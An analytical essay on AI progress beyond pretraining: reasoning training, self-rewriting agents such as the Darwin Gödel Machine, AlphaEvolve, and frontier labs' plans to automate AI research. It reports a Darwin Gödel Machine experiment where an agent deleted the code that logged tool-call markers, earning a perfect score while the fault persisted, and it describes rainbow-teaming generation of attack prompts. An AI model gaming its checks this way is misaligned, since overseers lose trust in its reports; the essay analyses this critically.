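A shortage of chips could explain much of this without any change in the scaling laws. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the hundredfold pattern would have meant a training run of about 10^27 arithmetic operations, which would have occupied around half of those chips for three months. OpenAI also needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments. Even a company with enough chips in total might not have them in one place, and training across several data centres is less efficient. Repeating a hundredfold increase every two years would require ten times the capacity each year, which You called unrealistic.

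Larger models are also more expensive to run. If a model does not fit in the memory of one closely connected group of chips, producing each token becomes slow and costly. This also affects reasoning training, in which the model must write a huge number of attempted solutions. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments, at a time when OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

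Developers could also improve models more cheaply by expanding post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's example of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI judged that the new reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. It also estimated, from limited data, that these methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

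The easy gains from reasoning training can't last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies were increasing compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, in Epoch AI's example, post-training would use as much compute as pretraining after eight months, and further growth would require much larger total compute budgets. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, likewise thought that pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

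A shortage of chips or a cheaper alternative would cause a pause, whereas a shortage of useful text would cause a more lasting slowdown. The models of 2025 do not settle which mattered more. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about eight times the training compute of GPT-5 by Epoch AI's rough estimates, yet scored 146.9 on the index against GPT-5's 150. This could mean that larger runs were bringing smaller gains, but the two companies also used different methods. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result. Pretraining had certainly slowed in the sense that leading models' training compute grew less than before, but the evidence that its returns had collapsed was much weaker.

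### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training usually starts with a pretrained model that has already learned to follow instructions. In a simplified version of one common method, it then works like this:

1. Researchers collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at a problem, say eight. Random choices among likely tokens make the attempts differ.
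3. A program gives each correct attempt a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25.
4. The program subtracts the average, so each correct attempt now counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.
5. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The process then repeats with new problems.

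Over many rounds of training, models tend to write longer solutions, check intermediate results and try another approach when one fails, because attempts that do these things are more often correct. The trained model writes out its reasoning this way when people use it, so some of the gain comes from better weights and some from the extra compute it uses on each question.

Pretraining uses text that already exists. In reasoning training, the model produces its own attempts at problems and is rewarded for correct results. It can discover solutions that nobody has written down, and training can continue even if internet text runs out. Reasoning training is therefore a new source of progress rather than more pretraining. Companies still need suitable problems and reliable checkers, which take work to build.

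The feedback is also sparse. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens gives the program 10,000 predictions to correct, but in reasoning training, a 10,000-token solution may receive only one score. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that further gains will therefore require a prohibitive amount of compute. Once reasoning training uses as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten or 100 requires a comparable increase in total training compute. Reasoning training could then run short of chips, as pretraining had.

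Reasoning training also depends on what the model can already do. If every attempt at a problem fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 0.16% for a model that solves it once in 10,000 tries. Better pretraining can raise the success rate on such hard problems, so the model has more successes to learn from during reasoning training.

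Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an unusually direct comparison of performance with and without reasoning training, because they share the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, which adds reasoning training, scores 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that R1 required about 18% more training compute in total. The 6.6-point difference is more than the best models without reasoning training had been gaining in a year, though some of it comes from R1's longer answers rather than from the extra training itself.

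### How much faster progress became

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year across the industry from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best score among models without reasoning training had risen by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group, using only models that set a record for their group on release. These were 13 reasoning models, up to June 2026, and ten others, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5.

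The next record also fit the reasoning trend. The trend line reaches 165.8 in mid-September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 that month. After two years, the index's growth had not clearly sped up or slowed down.

The two groups of models overlap by less than six months, and the later models also benefited from more research, better data and sometimes better pretraining, so the comparison between 14 and 6 points does not isolate reasoning training. The ratio also depends on how well the index compares easy benchmarks with hard ones, because a point on it has no natural size. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a Bayesian statistical model for the index on 4 November 2026, after Epoch AI had calculated these trends.

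In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated when progress had sped up without first sorting the models into groups. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had held the top score between December 2021 and December 2025, testing 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024, with progress rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's headline figure is a 90% acceleration, although these slopes give about 85%. Its 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so an acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain.

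The date is harder to reconcile with the usual explanation. April 2024 is five months before the release of the first reasoning models, and the entire 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also precedes it. The two fitted lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump, and a jump in September could make the bend appear too early. Some of the acceleration may also have come from improvements that preceded reasoning models.

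Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and tested how well each predicted later ones. Separate lines for reasoning and other models, which allowed for a jump, did best on three of four measures: the index, a set of mathematics benchmarks and the time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Reasoning models showed a jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models, though other accelerating curves also predicted well.

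The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. This result might be because companies had not concentrated their training on such conditions, but the data also included only about a year of models from before the change. The other measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming problems, whose answers programs can check easily. They are therefore good evidence of faster progress on the kinds of task that reasoning training rewards, but weaker evidence of faster progress on other tasks.

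### A second curve before GV's thesis

When GV called for new S-curves to complement pretraining in May 2026, reasoning models had already been available for 20 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released that April, scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, 24 points above GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model without reasoning training. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year, which would have added only about 7 points in the 14 months between the two releases. Other improvements explain part of the difference, but reasoning training had already produced much of the reasoning ability that GV presented as still to come.

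GV could reply that it wanted something more general, since it asked for "true reasoning" and scientific discovery. Sutskever complained in November 2025 that models did well on difficult benchmarks yet failed at some basic tasks. Rising scores in mathematics and programming do not by themselves show that this problem has been solved. Even so, GV needed to explain what reasoning training lacked and why self-improvement would supply it, and its post explained neither.

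Reasoning training is orthogonal to pretraining only in a limited sense. It learns from a different signal and can keep improving a model when new text is scarce. But it needs a pretrained model good enough to produce some correct attempts, and it competes with pretraining for the same chips. It is better described as multiplying pretraining's gains than as replacing pretraining. The DeepSeek comparison cannot confirm this multiplying effect because it covers only one pretrained model.

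The history therefore supports GV's broad point that AI can progress through more than one kind of training. It gives less support to the idea that the industry was still waiting for a complement to pretraining, or that the next one would have to come from self-improving code. The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 also indicate that progress in pretraining had sped up again.

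## 2019 to 2025: programs that rewrite themselves

The idea behind GV's proposed new curve is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary method for solving problems, a routine that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its goal and what is known about its environment. The proof routine searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would achieve more than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof routine.

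A machine that carries on unchanged can keep searching and may find something better, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile. This let Schmidhuber prove that every switch is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some are unprovable in principle, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The larger obstacle is practical, as an example in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows. Adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the model's training and the task. Nobody can derive such effects from axioms, so the Gödel machine remained theoretical for modern AI systems.

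### Searching without a fixed goal

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed a route to general AI that needed no proofs. Most researchers were designing the building blocks of intelligence by hand, and someone would eventually have to combine dozens or hundreds of them. Clune expected learning to replace this work, as it had in computer vision, where learned features overtook hand-designed ones from about 2012. An "AI-generating algorithm" would learn the architecture of neural networks, the algorithms that train them and the environments in which they train.

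Like GV, Clune cited evolution as evidence that such a process can produce intelligence, but added that evolution had needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that this route was more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, but expected hand-designed systems to perform better in the near to middle term.

The environments looked like the hardest part, because rewarding progress towards a distant goal often fails. In an example Clune takes from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, selecting bacteria by their IQ scores would achieve nothing, because the test can't distinguish between them. Rewarding progress can also exclude the work that leads to the goal. Microwave ovens came from radar research, which a programme to heat food faster would not have funded. Open-ended search therefore keeps solutions that are new and might be useful later, even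 if they score poorly now.

Novelty alone is not enough, because random noise is always new in a trivial sense. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or programs, and tries to predict the later ones. If ℓ(t, T) is the expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, the system is open-ended when it is both:

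- **Novel:** for every t and every later T, there is an item T′ after T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnable:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose a student who has seen ten aircraft designs predicts the 11th with an error of 2 and the 20th with an error of 5. The designs are novel because the error is larger for later ones. They are also learnable, because the error for the 20th falls to 3 once the student has seen 15. A television showing random noise stops being novel once the viewer has learned that every picture is equally likely. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next.

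By this definition, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is open-ended, though only within Go. POET, the algorithm that trains walkers on obstacle courses, must level off once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow. Hughes and colleagues also note that AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, began to plateau after about a month. Open-ended search can therefore have its own S-curve, with a ceiling that depends on how rich its environment is.

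Hughes and colleagues, including Tim Rocktäschel, now at Recursive, expected that training on existing data would soon plateau if companies relied on scale alone. They called foundation models (large pretrained models) and open-endedness "orthogonal dimensions", two years before GV used the word "orthogonal". They meant that the two complement each other, because open-ended search finds new knowledge while the model steers the search towards things that matter to people. This fits GV's talk of a complement, although it is unclear whether GV took "orthogonal" from their paper.

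"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" proves less than its title suggests. A superhuman AI would presumably be able to keep making discoveries, but this doesn't show how to build one. On that question, the paper argues that people seldom record the whole process of discovery, so a fixed dataset is unlikely to teach it. But reinforcement learning is one of the paper's own suggested remedies, and the first reasoning models, released three months later, learned from attempts they had generated themselves. The argument therefore supports adding something to pretraining, but not self-rewriting code in particular.

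### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues, with Clune as a senior author, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run commands and view files, but it can edit a file only by overwriting all of it. Each round then works like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the original.
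2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. **Modify the code.** The parent implements the proposal in its own codebase, which produces a child.
4. **Test the child.** It attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts about 50 more, and the strongest candidates on one benchmark attempt 200.
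5. **Store it.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score and n the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen. Agents that look unpromising therefore keep a chance of leading somewhere. The best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, descended from two agents that had scored below their own parents.

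After 80 rounds, the score on a subset of SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% using OpenAI's o3-mini. Those Polyglot figures cover the full benchmark. The final score on the 50 tasks that guided the search was 38.0%, which overstates the general improvement. The agents had learned to replace single passages of a file, to make several attempts at a task and to have another model choose the best one.

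Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In a version without recursion, the original agent makes every change instead of its improved successors. That version still achieved 19 of the 30 points the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so recursion added the other 11 and 10 points. The archive made a much larger difference, since the system hardly improved without it.

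Even the contribution of recursion is uncertain, because the versions did not cost the same. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without recursion. Some of the extra cost is a result of success, since better agents use more compute per task and qualify for more tests, but a comparison at equal cost would have been more informative. The gains without recursion tapered off early, though, which suggests that more money would not have closed the whole gap.

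If scaffolds multiply the gains from pretraining, a good one should also help other models. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The one evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.0% to 33.3%. The Polyglot gains of about one point are weak evidence that the improvements generalise, although Zhang and colleagues cite both results as support.

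In a side experiment, the researchers set the system to reduce a fault in Claude, which sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool when its input grew very long. Their software recorded each real tool call with special markers, and a checker searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate a fake call. One agent cheated by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. It got a perfect score after only two modifications, but the problem remained. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code, which is a bad sign for Recursive's plan to let a system write its own benchmarks.

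The language model stayed fixed throughout these experiments. The agents rewrote only the scaffold and couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because of the computing it would require. The agents improved none of Clune's three targets from 2019 (architectures, training algorithms and training environments).

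### What later versions changed

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, changed how parent agents are chosen. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that an agent with a high score may still produce poor children, so the system judges each agent by the pooled results of all its descendants. An agent that scores 30% can then be a better choice than one that scores 50%, if its descendants do well.

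Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this approach but gave the agents more evidence for each change. Earlier systems based a change on one failed attempt. Theirs also compares different agents' attempts at the same task, and one agent's attempts at different tasks, which helps separate recurring faults from accidents. Changing only the scaffold raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 has a lower score on the leaderboard, though it presumably did not have a scaffold evolved for this benchmark. The result is strong evidence that a fixed model can have much unused ability, at least on short programming exercises.

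In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve next, and they designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Clune also co-authored, made this step part of the code that the agents can edit. The new system did about as well as the old one on Polyglot. At predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, its score rose from 0 to 0.71, while the old system's median score stayed at 0.

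The zero is misleading because the first agent gave answers in the wrong format. A version of the old system adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, which was not significantly different from the new system's 0.71. But the new system clearly replaced the manual adaptation. It also developed general aids such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics were then better at producing agents that grade mathematics solutions, a task new to them. This is better evidence of learning to improve than a higher coding score. However, the models were still frozen, and Zhang and colleagues state that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

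### Rainbow teaming

GV presents rainbow teaming as a "continuous safety loop". The method uses the same kind of archive, but fills it with prompts that make a model misbehave. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the archive as a grid, with the type of risk along one side and the style of attack along the other. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another, for example turning a request about planning a crime into one about hacking. The program tries the new prompt on the target model, and a judging model decides whether it works better than the prompt already in the second cell. Developers can then use the collection to train the target to resist such attacks.

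People choose the categories in advance, which *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) lists as a limitation. The search can find better prompts for those categories but can't add a new kind of risk. It also tests a model's answers, whereas the agent that deleted the markers had interfered with the measurement. A self-improving system would need other safeguards against this kind of interference, such as checks it can't edit.

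### Is AI code?

GV's slogan, "AI is code, and now AI can code", describes the scaffold well but not the learned weights, which hold most of a model's ability. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, explain why editing only the scaffold should eventually stop helping. Suppose a system has a quality of 0.5, and the same model with the best scaffold it could build would reach 0.9. Further scaffold edits can add at most 0.4 in total, so the gains must shrink towards zero, and going beyond 0.9 requires a different model.

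The existence of such a ceiling is an assumption, and nobody has measured its height. The Qwen result suggests that it can be far above a model's starting score. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would hold a model fixed and add capabilities to its scaffold one at a time. They cite research in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat other methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one, as expected if the model sets the limit.

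*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Hexo Labs about its own system, offers more direct evidence. In that system, an AI chose between editing a scaffold and training the model inside it. The task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Scaffold edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, where it stalled. Training the model's weights raised it to 70.1%. However, the training rewarded the model for its programs' results on the same test cases used for the final score, so 70.1% probably overstates how well it would do on new cases. This is also only one example of a stall, and a better search might have found scaffold edits that raised accuracy further.

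Supporters of the slogan can reply that the weights also come from code. People write the training program, the recipe for selecting and mixing data, and the kernels (low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip). An AI can edit all of these. Zhang and colleagues envisioned agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model.

Programs that rewrite themselves still have to test their changes. This is easy for kernels because a new version should give the same results in less time. Hebbar and colleagues report a kernel for protein-structure prediction that takes 1,017 microseconds, compared with 1,161 for the previous best, and Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has also sped up kernels. Faster kernels make training cheaper, but they improve the model only if the developer spends the savings on more training or experiments.

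The Darwin Gödel Machine could test an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks for about $350, but testing a change to a model's data recipe or learning algorithm takes a training run. If each test required a $1 million training run, 80 rounds would cost $80 million. A search on small models would be cheaper but less reliable.

Training a model's weights is also not enough for recursive self-improvement if a different model proposes the changes. Hexo Labs' system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose changes but trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so Claude became no better at proposing the next change as gpt-oss-120b improved.

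## October 2025 to May 2026: the frontier labs plan to automate their own research

By the time GV published its thesis, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using AI to work on their own models, and OpenAI had set dates for automating its research.

### OpenAI's two dates

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two goals for automating AI research in a livestream on 28 October 2025, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Pachocki wanted OpenAI to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could use a large amount of compute to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". The goal for March 2028 was "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", a system that could carry out larger research projects on its own. Altman called this the core of OpenAI's research programme. Pachocki warned that the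 dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

The Information called an automated AI researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Pachocki said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern, which it defined as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Such an intern tests other people's ideas, so the 2028 goal is much closer to what GV had in mind.

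OpenAI planned to start from its existing reasoning models. Pachocki estimated that they could do tasks that take people about five hours, and expected them to handle longer tasks with better algorithms, more training and longer thinking. He saw "orders and orders of magnitude to go" in thinking time, since a scientific breakthrough would be worth using entire data centres for. In a 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki also called continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new experience, "the key". OpenAI was therefore already looking for sources of progress besides pretraining, as GV would later urge the industry to do.

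Pachocki gave two reasons for automating research. He expected faster scientific discovery to be AI's most important long-term effect. He also wanted automated researchers to help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because he thought AI could be smarter than people in many important respects within a decade.

Altman said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centres and chips over many years, roughly 2,000 times what Recursive raised in its first announced round. Most of that capacity would not go to automated research, but the gap is so large that Recursive could not win by outspending OpenAI.

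### What GPT-5.3-Codex did for its own development

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that it called its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes what early versions did:

- Researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run. It tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built tools that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from that of older ones.
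- Engineers used it to improve the harness, OpenAI's word for the scaffold, and to find the causes of bugs that affected users.
- During the launch, it adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.
- One researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn. It wrote simple text classifiers, ran them over all the session logs and reported the results.

People chose these tasks, and the announcement does not credit the model with a new training method. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that Codex had "built itself" an overstatement, because other software companies already used AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) described the same examples as "the early stages" and predicted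 much more automation within a year.

Both readings fit the evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine had more freedom than Codex, but over a smaller part of the system, since it chose how to rewrite its scaffold but did not change the language model. Codex worked on training a frontier model, but under human direction. A model that fixes its own training run can save its developers days of work without making its successor any better at research.

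OpenAI wrote that Codex had greatly accelerated its teams but did not say how much time it saved. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, up from 64.0% for its predecessor. On the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. These results do not measure time saved, and nobody knows what the model would have scored if people had done all the debugging.

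Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in March 2026 that AI could finish experiments over a weekend that had once taken him a week to code. But he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", The Decoder reported.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind had a system much closer to the one GV describes. It announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs through repeated variation and selection, on 14 May 2025, a year before Recursive came out of stealth. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

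1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluator, a function that gives each version one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, together with other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of the existing code and its replacement. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasional better ones.
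4. The evaluator runs the new program, usually on small or easy tests first. Programs that do well go on to harder ones.
5. Promising programs enter the database, and the process starts again from step 2.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps varied programs as well as the highest scorers, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. When AlphaEvolve's developers removed the evolutionary part and gave the model the same initial program every time, results were clearly worse. One of the best results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. The program that found the new method came from a series of 15 changes.

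### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

Google runs a very large number of computing jobs, and a program called Borg assigns them to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if half of its processor capacity is free. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each on one machine, the score is −3. If it would take half of the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory on another machine, the score is −5.8. Other things being equal, the job goes to the first machine, because using the two resources evenly makes it less likely that one runs out while the other is still plentiful. Google tested the formula on recent workloads that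 AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the formula had been in use for over a year.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini. Chips multiply large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using half of the matrix shapes for the search and the rest to test the result. An important kernel ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with the rule experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues estimate that the same work would have taken engineers several months, while Google DeepMind estimates weeks.

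Speeding up the kernel by 23% cut training time by only 1% because the kernel was a small part of training. If it now runs 1.23 times as fast, it must have accounted for about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. If each round took three months and saved another 1%, halving the training time would take about 17 years. Many such searches can run at once, so progress could be faster.

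A year later, Google was using AlphaEvolve for more of its work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published on 7 May 2026, described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of its AI chips. AlphaEvolve had proposed a counterintuitive circuit that engineers built into those chips. Outside companies used it too, including the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The post, published six days before Recursive came out of stealth, concluded that the next breakthroughs would come from "algorithms that can learn, evolve and optimize themselves".

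### How close this is to the search GV describes

AlphaEvolve, a system from another part of Alphabet, was designing optimisations for Gemini's kernels at least a year before GV wrote that engineers design each optimisation by hand. It keeps an archive of programs, uses a language model to vary them, runs the experiments itself and builds on what works. It can also evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, which are a small part of its scaffold, and Novikov and colleagues found that it did worse without this.

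The main difference between AlphaEvolve and Recursive's system is who decides what counts as an improvement. AlphaEvolve's developers say that people define "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". In GV's description, Recursive's system would also find its own limitations and write its own benchmarks. That would remove a good deal of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Letting the system write its own benchmarks would also remove a safeguard present in AlphaEvolve, which can't edit its evaluator.

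AlphaEvolve also needs results that a program can check with a reasonable amount of computing. Novikov and colleagues considered about 100 compute-hours per proposed solution feasible. That is enough to time a kernel or train a small model, but not for the full training runs that changes to pretraining require. GV's post does not explain how Recursive would avoid needing that much computing.

The search method was not exclusive to either company. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve and use language models for discovery: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025. An investor could no longer assume that only Recursive's founders knew how to build the basic loop of proposing, testing and keeping code.

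### Anthropic's code and Amodei's forecast

Anthropic's leaders talked more about what was already happening than about a research goal. In March 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, Tech Newsday reported in *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, said Claude wrote all the code he shipped in December 2025.

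Whether Amodei's 90% prediction came true depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the prediction in autumn 2025, a little over seven months after he made it, and concluded that it had not come true on a reasonable reading. AI perhaps wrote most of Anthropic's code by then, and 90% on some teams. Counting every script that AI ran once and threw away might have brought the total to 90%. Anthropic's later *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

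Amodei thought companies would usually still need just as many engineers, who could edit Claude's code, write the hardest 10% or supervise a group of models. But their work was changing, and Cherny told Fortune (2026) that his team now hired mostly generalists.

Amodei made his forecast about research in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI that he published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up work on Anthropic's next models because it wrote much of the company's code. He thought this feedback loop might be only one to two years from the point where "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next". That would be between January 2027 and January 2028, before OpenAI's date for a fully automated researcher. Amodei gave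 this forecast as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than past trends suggest, not as a deadline for Anthropic's researchers.

The forecast also goes far beyond the evidence about code. If writing code takes a third of a researcher's time, an AI that does all of it instantly makes the researcher at most 1.5 times as productive. Someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for the chips and interpret the results. A model that built its successor autonomously would have to choose the experiments and interpret the results itself, and in January 2026 the share of code written by AI was weak evidence of whether a model could do that.

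### What was left for GV to argue

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A research intern, then a fully automated researcher | Algorithms that improve Google's chips, data centres and AI models | AI that builds the next generation by itself (forecast) |
| Date | September 2026 and March 2028 | None in the AlphaEvolve announcements | One to two years from January 2026 |
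| Starting point | Its reasoning models | Gemini | Claude |
| People's role | Direct the intern | Define the problem and the evaluator | Edit, write the hardest code, supervise models |
| Reason given | Faster science and alignment research | Cheaper computing and scientific discovery | Faster work on the next models |

By May 2026, the field therefore shared the aim of automating AI research, and GV's slogan about AI and code applied at least as well to Recursive's much larger competitors. To justify backing Recursive in particular, GV had to identify an advantage in the company's method, focus or team.

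The best candidate for a new method is automating the choice of what to improve and how to measure it, which AlphaEvolve leaves to people. Recursive does not have to divide its chips between research and hundreds of millions of users, but its focus is a weaker argument than it would have been a year earlier, because Altman had already put the automated researcher at the centre of OpenAI's research.

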